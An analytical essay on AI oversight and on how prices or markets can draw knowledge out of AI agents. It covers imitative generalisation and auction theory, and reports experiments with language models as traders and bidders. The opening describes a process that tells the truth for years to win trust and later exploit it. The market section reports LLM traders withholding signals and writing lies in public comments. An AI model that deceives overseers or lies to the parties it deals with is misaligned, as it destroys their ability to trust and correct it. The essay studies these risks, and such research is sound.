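Another thousand successes would not change the 20%, because the first two hypotheses predict them equally well. One participant worried that the doubt might sometimes stay close to 50%, and that a scheme that has to rely on many such judgements would not be safe. Christiano replied that such an error is catastrophic only if the process is actively trying to push the system off course. But that possibility is the reason for having an overseer. A process might tell the truth for years to win trust that it later exploits, and its past answers would not reveal this.

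To rule this out, the overseer has to learn something about what happens inside the process. Christiano thought this might take much less than a full explanation, because the overseer needs to know which facts the process contains but not how it uses them. For example, software that fits a straight line to data probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though choosing the line by hand would have been far harder for the user.

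### Writing out what a model has learned

Trained models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Their skill lies in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which nobody can translate into sentences. A developer can question a model about what it has learned, but can train it to answer well only on questions where people can recognise a good answer. On harder questions, the model may give the answer a person would have given, even if it has learned enough to give a better one. The overseers then lack the knowledge they need to find the flaws in a plan that looks good to them.

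Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains Christiano's proposal for getting such knowledge into a form that people can inspect, which is to search for it in readable form from the start instead of training a model and then trying to interpret it. Her example is sorting photographs of dogs by breed, for people who don't know the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary image classifier may learn to label as a husky any picture with a lot of white in its lower half, because that rule fits the labelled photographs.

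Imitative generalisation looks for a set of written instructions, *z*, that people find plausible and that would lead them to the right labels. If *x* is a photograph and *y* is its label, the search maximises

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

P(*z*) is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any labels. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person following the instructions would assign to the correct label. Asking people about every possible set of instructions would take too long, so two models learn to imitate their judgements.

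Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs of huskies and three candidate rules. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Rule for "husky" | Plausibility | Probability given to each correct label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | −12.0 |
| A picture with white in its lower half | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 | −18.9 |
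| A small dog with short hair | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | −237.2 |

The labels eliminate the small-dog rule but don't distinguish between the other two. People choose between those using their sense of what a breed is. They then use the chosen rule to label some of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a final model learns to imitate those labels.

In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from the instructions alone, so knowledge missing from the instructions can't improve the score. A simpler scheme would reward a model for correct predictions and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but the model could then give explanations that don't match how it makes its predictions.

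Recognizing dog breeds is an example of Polanyi's problem. Someone who can tell a husky from a malamute at a glance may rely on unconscious pattern recognition that no list of features can match, and Barnes expects breeds to be much harder to explain than to teach by example. Diagrams would help with dogs because people are good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

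A manual of instructions for everything an image model knows would also be enormous, so Barnes suggests using amplification or debate to find the parts that matter for a given question. Question decomposition would then be a way to read the manual. It is less suited to judging whether the manual is plausible, because the entries can interact. One page may say that ear shape identifies a breed, and another that owners often crop the ears. Each looks reasonable alone, and a copy who sees only one page will not notice that the second undermines the first.

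Barnes also describes a version in which *z* is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as that neuron 327 detects dog ears. This lets some skills stay tacit. A blind person with only written instructions would have to work through a photograph pixel by pixel, but could label it fairly easily if given the outputs of the parts that detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats. The danger is that a note may be false. If a note calls the network's snow detector a "husky detector", it still fits every labelled photograph. People can catch the mistake only by looking at the connections and seeing that the detector responds to snow alone, not to ears or coat.

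There is some evidence that people can learn from examining a model's internals. OpenAI built Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons in vision models respond to, and Barnes reports that the team learned a lot about identifying dog breeds from it. But people are already good at recognising things by sight, and nobody knows whether everything a network has learned can be put in a form people can understand. Barnes calls the proposal a research programme more than a working algorithm.

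### Leaving the decision with the holder

A market doesn't put tacit knowledge into words either. It lets the holder act on the knowledge and reveal only a bid.

Suppose a city asks garages to quote for repairing a bus that keeps stalling. Two of them would have to take the engine apart, which means ten hours' work, and they ask for 450. The mechanic with the good ear has heard the engine, expects to need two hours, and asks for 200. The city accepts, and the bus runs again. The city has benefited from the mechanic's skill without acquiring it, and its own staff cannot learn from the price of 200 how to recognise a failing engine.

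An orchestrator could get the same benefit by giving the mechanic the whole job and not asking how he does it. So tacit knowledge is mainly an argument for leaving decisions with skilled people, and only partly an argument for prices. Prices also help choose among those people. An orchestrator might know that the mechanic has fixed 46 of his last 50 buses, but the mechanic may also have a feeling about this particular engine, and he can act on it by bidding low without having to defend it. This advantage disappears if he misjudges what he can do.

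The case for leaving a skill with its holder also weakens if the skill can be passed on without words. An apprentice can pick up the mechanic's ear by working beside him for two years. Software can learn some of an employee's habits from records of the work, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observed. An AI agent's skills are even easier to transfer, because whoever owns the model can copy its weights, and the copy has every skill of the original. A firm can therefore bring its agents' tacit knowledge under central control without understanding it. But it can't copy an agent that someone else owns, and copying a skill doesn't make it easier to inspect.

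Inspection hardly matters for the bus, because the bus either runs or it doesn't, and a garage that guesses badly loses money. The choice between two transit designs is harder, because the real results arrive ten years late. A trader who has won a thousand bets that were settled within a week may back the first design on a hunch. Those wins are weak evidence that the hunch is sound on a question nobody can settle in time. This is the same doubt that remained at 20% for the process with the perfect record, and a market has no special way to remove it.

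Overseers in this position need reasons, and they can at least use the hunch to decide where to look. Suppose the bridge inspector has seen no slipping joint but feels that something is wrong with South Bridge. She can't say what, so a tree of questions would probably get nothing useful from her, but in a market she could bet that the bridge will fail an inspection this year. If she has a good record and stakes a large sum, the city has grounds to send a crew with ultrasound equipment. A crack would give the city a reason anyone can check. If the crew finds nothing, the city still has to decide how far to trust her.

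## How much a price can carry

If the bridge inspector placed a bet, the city would see only a change in the price. Since the 1970s, economists and computer scientists have worked out how much information prices can convey, and experimenters have tested whether people and language models trade well enough for the theory to apply. Nearly every result holds only for some kinds of question.

### The fewest numbers that will do

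Leonid Hurwicz, as well as Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, measured how much communication prices save, which Hayek never did. In their set-up, someone announces a plan for who gets what, along with numbers meant to prove that the plan is efficient, so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Each person checks the announcement against what they privately know and accepts or rejects it. If everybody accepts, the plan must be efficient. Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter asked how few numbers such an announcement can contain.

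If 100 people trade tin and glass for money, an announcement based on prices gives the prices of tin and glass and how much of each good every person buys or sells. Purchases have to balance sales, so the last person's trades follow from the other 99 people's, which leaves 2 + 2 × 99 = 200 numbers. Each person accepts the announcement if they would choose their listed trades at those prices. They never have to describe what they would pay for every possible combination of tin and glass.

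*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) summarizes earlier work showing that no method can prove a plan efficient with fewer numbers than competitive prices use. In 1982 James Jordan added that competitive prices are the only method that uses so few numbers and leaves nobody worse off than if they had refused to trade.

The proofs need a rule against smuggling several numbers inside one. Without it, someone could send 0.37 and 0.52 as the single number 0.3572 by alternating their digits, and the count of numbers sent would no longer measure how much information was sent. The rule excludes such codes because small errors ruin them. If 0.3572 arrives as 0.36, the receiver decodes it as 0.30 and 0.60.

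The proofs also assume that goods can be divided into any amount, that large producers have no cost advantage over small ones, and that people like a mixture of goods at least as much as the extremes. They concern checking a plan, which is easier than finding one. Lange's board, for example, had to try four prices for steel before orders matched output.

Within these limits, prices are suited to dividing something among many users who each care mainly about their own share, such as computing time among a thousand agents. They are less suited to choosing which bridge to close, because everyone gets the same outcome. Economists have extended the results to shared goods, but each person then needs a separate price, which removes much of the simplicity. A city with one such choice to make would do better to ask people how each closure would affect them.

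### When the parts belong together

Prices for separate items can fail when the items come in whole units and are worth more together. Suppose the city can close a road on Monday night and on Tuesday night. A repair crew needs both nights for a job worth 3,000. A film company would pay 2,000 for either night and has no use for a second. The crew should get both nights, since 3,000 is more than 2,000.

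No pair of nightly prices leads to that result. Each night must cost at least 2,000 to keep the film company away, so both nights cost at least 4,000, more than the job is worth to the crew. The city can solve this by also setting a price for both nights together. If one night costs 2,100 and both cost 2,500, the crew buys both and the film company buys nothing.

Two nights need three prices, one for each night and one for the pair. In general, *L* items form 2*ᴸ* − 1 combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 items.

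Nisan and Segal prove that no procedure avoids this in the worst case. Any method that always finds the best division must also find prices that support it, possibly with a different price for each person and each combination. This holds even when everyone answers honestly. When values are unrestricted, finding the best division takes at least as much communication as having one person state a value for every combination. Segal later described the link between solutions and prices as a formal version of Hayek's insight.

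The proof also applies to planners. An orchestrator that asks 20 agents how much effort each set of tasks would take faces the same exponential growth in communication as an auctioneer. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't generally help, because any method that guarantees a better result than selling all the items to one buyer as a single lot still needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

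It becomes manageable only if somebody knows in advance what kind of values to expect.

| What is known in advance | Communication needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Exponential, even to guarantee a good approximation |
| Each extra item adds less value than the one before | Exponential for the best division |
| Items are substitutes, so a higher price for one never makes a buyer want less of another | Manageable, with one price per item |
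| Items are identical | As many numbers as items for the best division, and far less for a close approximation |

Work for AI agents often has related parts. An agent that has read one file of a program can translate a neighbouring file with less work than an agent starting fresh. If the orchestrator knows which files are related, it can assign them as a block, with or without an auction. Separate prices are better suited to jobs such as looking up 500 unrelated addresses, where the work an agent needs to do for one address hardly depends on which others it has. If the agents know about the connections and the orchestrator doesn't, it can let them request the combinations they want. This may work well when only a few combinations matter, but it isn't guaranteed to in every case.

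### A price or an order

An asker can often send each agent only one short message. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares two such messages from a central office to a producer whose costs the office does not know. The office can order a quantity, or it can set a price and let the producer choose the most profitable quantity.

He started from the view that neither is easier to get right, because the office needs the same information to choose the best price as to choose the best quantity. He called the idea that prices save messages "a pretty thin reed" on which to rest a case for them. His own comparison concerns what happens afterwards, when the office's estimate of costs turns out to be wrong. The advantage of naming a price over giving an order is

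Δ = σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″).

*C*″ is how fast the cost of one more unit rises as output grows. *B*″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit is less useful than the last. σ² is the variance of the office's error in estimating the cost of one more unit. If Δ is positive, the office should name a price.

Suppose the city pays an agent to search old inspection reports. The city estimates that 10 hours is the right amount and that the tenth hour costs the agent 20 credits. The true cost is equally likely to be 1 credit higher or lower, so σ² = 1. Each additional hour costs 2 credits more than the one before, so *C*″ = 2.

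If the city orders 10 hours, it gets 10 hours whatever they cost. If it offers 20 credits an hour, the agent works 10.5 hours when its costs are low and 9.5 when they are high. This adjustment saves σ²/(2*C*″) = 1/4 of a credit on average. But the amount of searching now varies, and the city's loss from that variation depends on *B*″.

- With *B*″ = −1, the loss is 1/8, so prices win by 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.
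- With *B*″ = −4, the loss is 1/2, so orders win by 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

A price offer always makes this agent change its hours by half an hour, because the agent considers its own costs and not how quickly the city's benefit falls off. The ideal change is 1/3 of an hour when *B*″ = −1 and 1/6 when *B*″ = −4. The city could get the ideal amount by asking the agent its costs and then ordering the right number of hours.

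| Method | Gain over a fixed order if *B*″ = −1 | Gain over a fixed order if *B*″ = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Name a price of 20 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| Ask about costs, then give an order | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Weitzman left out such exchanges because he thought detailed instructions for every possible case were expensive to write and hard to follow, and because a producer that knows its costs may gain by misstating them. Both problems are smaller when an orchestrator deals with its own sub-agents. But when *B*″ = −1, asking improves on the price by only 1/24 of a credit, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

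Orders are best when a small shortfall does great harm. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply some of them may be wasteful, but offering a price could bring too few. Another example is a shortage of ball bearings inside a large manufacturer, which can leave machines idle all the way down the line. Software is similar, since a program missing one file may not run at all. A price makes more sense for gathering evidence when the next document is likely to be about as useful as the last.

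Prices also work better with more producers, if the producers' costs vary independently. With *n* similar producers, the loss from a varying total is divided by *n*, because one producer's extra hours tend to offset another's missing hours. In the case where orders were better by 1/4 with a single agent, the two methods are equal with two agents, and prices are better by 1/8 with four. If all the producers' costs rise and fall together, having more producers doesn't help. This may well be true of copies of one model that do similar work, which weakens the case for prices inside a tree of copies.

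The formula assumes that errors are small, that surprises in cost are unrelated to surprises in benefit, and that the message can't be changed for some time. An orchestrator that can correct its instructions every few seconds avoids much of the problem. Weitzman also noticed that private firms almost never use prices to allocate resources internally. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a limited scale about ten years earlier and gone back to ordinary planning.

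### Markets that compute an answer

These results all concern resources. To find out whether something is true, an asker can instead use a market where people trade a yes share, which pays 1 if the answer is yes. In *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005) treated such a market as a computer and asked which questions it can answer.

In the model, each trader privately knows one bit, a 0 or a 1. The traders all start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of bits is. In every round, each trader bids what they currently think the share is worth, and the average bid becomes the public price. The traders then use the price to infer what they can about the other bits, and bid again.

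In one example, two traders each hold one bit. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the traders bet on whether at least one bit is 1 (the OR function). A trader with a 1 knows the answer is yes and bids 1. A trader with a 0 thinks the chance is one half and bids 0.5. If the bits are 0 and 1, the first price is 0.75. The trader with the 0 can tell from this price that the other bid 1, so both bid 1 in the next round. If both bits are 0, the first price is 0.5. Each trader can then tell that the other doesn't have a 1 either, and the price falls to 0.

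Another question is whether exactly one bit is 1 (the XOR function, or "exclusive or"). Whichever bit a trader has, the answer is yes only if the other trader has the opposite one, and the chance of that is one half. So both always bid 0.5, and they learn nothing from the price.

| Bits | OR, first price | OR, second price | XOR, first price | XOR, second price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
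| 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The price in the XOR market stays at 0.5 forever, as it would in a market on whether the delivered connector matches the customer's order. Someone who asked each trader "What is your bit?" would have the answer at once.

Feigenbaum and colleagues prove exactly which yes-or-no questions are safe. The price is sure to reach the truth, whatever beliefs the traders start with, if and only if the question is a weighted threshold. Such a question gives each bit *x*ᵢ a fixed weight *w*ᵢ, and the answer is yes when

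*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ 1.

For OR, both weights can be 1. "Are at least two of the three warning signs present?" is a threshold with weights of 1/2. XOR has no suitable weights. Either bit alone must bring the total to at least 1, so each weight must be at least 1. But then both bits together bring the total to at least 2, even though the answer should be no.

For a threshold question about *n* bits, the price reaches the true answer within *n* rounds. Some threshold questions need at least *n*/2 rounds, so even a market that reaches the true answer may take 50 rounds to combine 100 facts. An asker who knew whom to ask could collect all 100 in one round.

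The failure on XOR depends on the starting beliefs being evenly balanced. If everyone knows that the first bit is 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7, the first price is 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 or 0.65, depending on the bits, and each price identifies one combination. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.52, the four possible prices lie between 0.485 and 0.515. The traders could still work out the answer from an exact price, but rounding to the nearest 0.05 would make all four the same. Real prices also move for reasons unrelated to what anyone knows.

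The asker could fix the XOR market by opening two more markets, one for each bit. Trader 1 would bid exactly 0 or 1 in the first, and trader 2 would do the same in the second. But this fix relies on decomposing the question. The general remedy is to trade enough different shares to distinguish every combination of facts, which for 30 bits again means about a billion shares.

A market can therefore add up facts when each is known to count for or against the answer. The slipping joint and the low railway arch are both reasons to close South Bridge first, whatever else is true. Direct questions are better when the meaning of one fact depends on another, provided the asker knows which facts to ask for. If the asker doesn't know, a market may miss the answer too.

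These theorems also assume that traders bid what they believe and must trade in every round. Economists have shown that perfectly rational, risk-neutral people will not bet against each other purely because they have different information. An offer to sell at 0.5 is a sign that the seller knows something, so a careful buyer declines. A market set up only to collect information usually needs someone to pay people to take part.

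### Facts that cost something to find

So far the traders have had their facts from the start, but facts can be expensive to find. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices revealed everything anyone discovered, nobody could profit from discovering it.

Suppose a share pays 100 credits if South Bridge passes its next inspection. Everyone thinks the chance is one half, so the price is 50. An ultrasound test that would show whether the bridge will pass costs 10. If the price jumped to the true value as soon as anyone ran the test, the tester would spend 10 and have no chance to trade at 50. Nobody would test, and the price would stay at 50. But then a trader who ran the test could expect to make 50 on a share, or 40 after paying for the test. So the market cannot settle into a state where the price reveals everything, or into one where nobody tests.

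Grossman and Stiglitz resolved this by adding noise. Some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, so nobody can be sure why the price has moved. More traders run the test until the profit from it only covers its cost. In a simplified version of the example, the price of a sound bridge would stop at about 90, and the remaining error of about 10 would cover what the tester spent.

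*Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (2026) extends this kind of model to traders who each have a different signal. An algorithm weighs each trader's signal against the public price, which is the better guide when there is little noise. But a trader who followed only the price would add no information to it, and if many did the same, the market would lose the private facts it was supposed to combine.

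This problem affects tests and long investigations, but hardly affects the hospital porter, who learned about the emergency department at work for free. If the city already knows it wants an ultrasound, it should order one for 10 credits rather than wait for a trader to find the test profitable. A market may be the better choice when the city doesn't know which investigation would be useful, but somebody has to fund the reward.

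The usual way to fund it is an automatic market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade and adjusts the price after every purchase. Under Robin Hanson's logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the probability of yes from *p* to *r* earns

*b* log(*r*/*p*)

if the answer is yes, where *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. With *b* = 100, the first trader to learn that the bridge is sound can move the price from 0.5 almost to 1 and earn about 69. A second trader who runs the same test earns almost nothing. The first tester is paid even though her trade reveals everything, which avoids Grossman and Stiglitz's difficulty for tests that cost less than 69. But the sponsor has to choose *b* before knowing what needs testing, and a more expensive test will not happen.

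### People as traders

*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988) reports the best-known laboratory test. In experiments of this kind, the value of a share depends on which of several states is true, say X, Y or Z. Half the traders might learn that the state is not X, and the rest that it is not Y. Nobody knows the state, but the traders' combined information is enough to identify it as Z. The experimenter observes whether the price settles at Z's value.

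Plott and Sunder found that the market combined traders' information when they traded a single share that was worth the same to everyone. When the share was worth different amounts to different traders, the market combined very little of their information, probably because a high bid could come from either a trader with good news or one who would value the share highly anyway.

Economists cited these results for decades as evidence for Hayek's view of prices, but the results came from only a few observations. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, repeated the key tests with a sample large enough to give reliable results, and largely failed to reproduce the original findings. They then tried markets with a separate share for each state, where each share paid all its holders the same amount. These markets reliably combined the traders'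 information. Many prediction markets have this form, so the finding is encouraging for an asker who can list the possible answers beforehand. Corgnet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that success is "fragile" and depends on limited circumstances.

Prices can also miss much of the private information that an asker most needs from a market. A 2021 analysis by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth, cited by Galanis (2026) in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, covered 664 experimental markets from five studies. It found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

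### Language models as traders

Galanis then ran what is probably the first experiment in which language models with private facts trade in a prediction market. Each market has three traders and three signals, such as whether sales in a certain country will exceed 1 million. Each signal is equally likely to be yes or no. The traders know the rule that turns the signals into an answer, and together they always have enough information to work out the answer. They take turns trading with an automatic market maker of the kind described above, whose price starts at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

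In the easy version, the answer is yes if at least two signals are yes. Trader 1 sees that the first signal is yes, puts the chance of a yes answer at 0.75, and trades until the price matches. Trader 2 infers from the price that the first signal was yes, sees that the second is also yes, and moves the price to 1.

In the very hard version, the answer is yes only if exactly two signals are yes, and each trader sees the two signals that belong to the others. All three signals are in fact yes, so the answer is no. Ideal traders would reach it like this:

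1. Trader 1 sees two yeses. The answer depends on the unseen signal, so the price goes to 0.5. Had trader 1 seen two noes, the price would have gone to 0, so everyone learns that trader 1 saw at least one yes.
2. Trader 2 also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third signal had been no, trader 2 could have combined this with the first price and known the answer. Since the price hasn't moved, the third signal must be yes.
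3. Trader 3 sees that the first two signals are yes, infers that the third is too, and moves the price to 0.

The price never changes between the first two steps, and trader 3 has to realize what that means. In theory, rational traders should find the truth in all four versions. In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and in April ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column of the table counts a market as correct if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

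| Version | Answer is yes if | Signals | Median price of the right answer, January | Correct markets, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are yes | all yes | almost 1 | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three are yes | one no | almost 1 | 100% |
| Hard | all three are yes | all yes | 0.73 | 51.4% |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes | all yes | 0.50 | 16.7% |

The medium version is easier than the hard one because trader 3 holds the "no" and can tell the answer without reading the price. A good result there shows that a market can let the best-informed agent decide. The hard version is a fairer test of whether agents combine what they know, and even the April models passed it only about half the time.

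The April models did better than the January ones on the easier versions but not on the hardest, where the January models had been right in 18.7% of markets. Markets that ended confidently on the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, while those that ended close to 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A price close to 0.5 is less likely to mislead an asker, but the asker learns nothing from it. Galanis compares the limit with that of people, who in similar games rarely reason more than two steps about what others know. Stronger models have appeared since April and may have moved the limit.

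The average trader also lost money in the January markets, £46 from a starting sum of £1,000, although in theory each should have made a profit on average. Only the third to trade, who could learn from the other two, made money. Agents that had to cover their own costs would soon stop trading, or would all wait for somebody else to go first.

Letting the traders post public comments did not significantly change accuracy. Traders had a reason to withhold their signals, since revealing one meant giving up the chance to profit from it later. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes, and a model that judged the comments found both withheld signals and lies. A trader has no later chance to profit after its last turn, yet the first two traders were hardly more open on their last turns than before.

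Markets can also go wrong when traders have no private facts to combine. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models trade an asset and found behaviour ranging from sensible pricing to speculative bubbles. Markets that mixed several models could swing widely without outside news, so a price change among such agents doesn't necessarily mean that any of them has learned something. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a speculative outline for a central bankers' conference, Brunnermeier (2026) adds that prices may become harder to interpret when people can't translate the traders' reasons into human concepts.

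Asking two traders what they knew could have replaced the hardest of Galanis's markets. Trader 1 knows the second and third signals, and trader 2 knows the first and third, so honest replies from both would reveal all three. The experiment didn't test direct questioning, because the comments were voluntary and came from agents competing for profit. An orchestrator that owns all three agents can ask them directly. If the agents belong to three different firms, the orchestrator has to make an honest reply worth more to each agent than the profit from keeping its signals secret.

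## Whether AI agents know their own abilities well enough to bid

Galanis gave each trader its private facts, but an agent bidding for a job has to supply its own by estimating how likely it is to do the job well. If the asker can estimate this as well as the agent can, an auction only adds overhead. If the agent misjudges it, the auction may give the job to the wrong agent.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, worked out when bidding helps and then tested whether AI models can do what it requires.

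### When bids beat a fixed rule

The model has two agents, a strong, expensive one called H and a weaker, cheap one called L. Whether an agent succeeds depends on its general ability, the task's difficulty, and how well the agent happens to suit that task. The asker knows only the first two, but each agent also knows the third, and so knows whether it will succeed.

Suppose a finished task is worth 10, L costs 1 to run and H costs 3. The table gives the value of the result minus the cost of running the agents.

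| Who can do the task | How often | Always use L | Always use H | Run both | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only L | 10% | 9 | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| Only H | 30% | −1 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Both | 50% | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 10% | −1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| **Average** | | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

In the market, the asker pays only for success, so agents that know they can't do the task stay out. Those that know they can will accept any payment that covers their cost, and the asker takes the cheapest offer. The three fixed rules happen to tie with these invented numbers, and in every row the market does at least as well as each of them. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market does at least as well whenever the task is worth more than H costs and H costs more than L.

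The proof depends on agents knowing what they can do. If L believed it could do everything, it would win every auction, and the market would do no better than always using L. The result doesn't require prices, because an asker could make the same choices by asking each agent "Can you do this?" if the agents answered honestly.

In practice, an agent can bid usefully with only a rough idea of whether a task suits it, as long as that idea adds something to what the asker already knows.

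AI models may not have even that much to add, because there are only a few leading models and whoever runs a system can test them all. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that even someone who knows how a model works can't fully predict which tasks it will solve or how much computing it will use. They add that an agent combines a model with tools, software and information from its operator, which an asker at another firm may not be able to see.

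Their first reply shows that the asker lacks the knowledge, but the agent may lack it too. The second is more convincing, because a hospital's agent can tell whether it has access to the hospital's removal plans, and the city could not learn this by testing the underlying model.

### Forecasts on 93 software tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from about a dozen Python projects. Each report comes with tests that show whether a fix works. Six models read each report and estimated their chance of fixing the bug in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with the results of actual attempts.

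| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Tokens expected | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

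The models were about equally good at the work, with pass rates between 75.3% and 80.6%, but the average chance of passing they gave themselves ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than assigning every task the average pass rate.

All six also underestimated how many tokens they would use, with the typical forecast about a fifth of actual use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found the same bias in every model it tested on coding tasks, and only a modest correlation between forecasts and actual use. In its tests, forecasting usually cost less than half as much as doing the task, but for two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much as the task. Collecting such forecasts from ten agents in an auction could easily cost more than doing the work.

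### From a wrong estimate to a wrong winner

To turn a forecast into a bid, suppose an agent receives *b* if it succeeds and pays a penalty if it fails. It breaks even when its expected payment, *p* × *b*, covers its running cost and the expected penalty, so its lowest acceptable bid is

*b* = (cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

Suppose three agents each have an 80% chance of success, a running cost of 0.10 and a penalty of 2 for failure. One knows its chance, one thinks it is 63%, and one thinks it is 93%. Each bids separately against a reserve price, the most the asker will pay, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the bid is below the reserve price, the agent gets the job and receives the reserve price if it succeeds. The bid therefore affects only whether an agent wins, not how much it receives, so an agent gains nothing by misstating its break-even price.

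| Chance the agent believes | Bid | Auctions won | Average profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.33 | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 37.5% | 0.056 |
| 93% | 0.26 | 74% | 0.002 |

The cautious agent is as good as the others but never gets work, because any agent that puts its chance of success below 70% bids above 1 and cannot win. The overconfident agent wins about twice as often as the accurate one, but it takes so many badly paid jobs that it earns almost nothing. If all three competed for the same job, the overconfident one would win whenever anyone did.

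Fradkin and Krishnan ran this kind of auction on the 93 tasks, with the same penalty in dollars and the same range of reserve prices. They calculated each model's bids from its forecasts of success and token use. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions, Claude Opus 4.5 won 28.2% and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although all three had solved the same share of tasks. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 for a bidder that knew which tasks it could solve.

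Gemini's reported profit of $0.303 per task was the highest, but it is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty. If Gemini won the tasks it failed as often as the ones it solved, penalties alone would have cost it about 0.846 × 0.194 × 2 ≈ $0.33 per task. The win rates are therefore better evidence than the profits.

### Right on average but wrong about the task

A simple remedy is to tell each model its record. Fradkin and Krishnan added a short summary to the prompt with the model's pass rate on the other tasks, the average chance of success it had stated, and how much it had underestimated its token use. The average stated chance rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual pass rate of 79.0%. Calibration error, the average gap between stated chances and actual success rates, fell from 0.107 to 0.062.

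But average profit in the auctions only fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. Krishnan and Fradkin, in *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, explain that a bidder's estimates can be right on average and still not help decide which agent should do which task. Suppose one agent can fix every database bug and no display bugs, and another can do the reverse. If half the bugs are of each kind and both agents always put their chance of success at 50%, both are perfectly calibrated, but an auction can only choose between them by price or at random.

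The usual measure of whether forecasts separate successes from failures is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Even a high score may not be enough for an auction, because it compares one agent's forecasts across different tasks, while the asker has to compare different agents' forecasts for the same task. If all the agents find the same tasks hard, each could score well even if their forecasts didn't help the asker choose between them.

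*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a study of 20 models on six benchmarks, suggests in its title that models may usually lack self-knowledge specific to each of them. If so, an asker could learn as much about a task's difficulty from one model as from an auction among several.

### A market of six models

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for real work on 50 of the tasks. Each model stated a price, a chance of success and a completion time. The operator scored the bids on price, stated chance, expected running cost and a penalty for failure, and gave the task to the model with the highest score. If that model failed, a different one could try once. Each attempt was a single patch, which the model could not test before submitting.

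The market solved 29 tasks and GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24, each with up to two attempts per task. Both solved 18 of the tasks, only the market solved 11, and only GPT-5.2 solved six. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (the *p*-value was 0.3). The market also used a third more tokens, partly because several models had to read each task before bidding.

Even a real improvement could come from having six different models rather than from the bidding. To separate the two, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that used information about the tasks and workers to assign the tasks. They also ran the market twice more, the second of these with each model's record added before it bid.

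| Arrangement | Tasks solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, bidders shown their own record | 28 |

The first two market runs used nominally the same set-up, but their scores differed by six tasks. That is more than the difference between the router and either run, and more than the five tasks that bidders seemed to gain from seeing their records. The market with records did better than the second run and slightly worse than the first. So the trial doesn't show whether a router or a market is better, or whether the records helped. Finding out would take many repeated runs or many more tasks.

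Fradkin and Krishnan blame the low second score mainly on Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and then did poorly. The auction results are consistent with this, but a single run of 50 tasks is weak evidence for any explanation.

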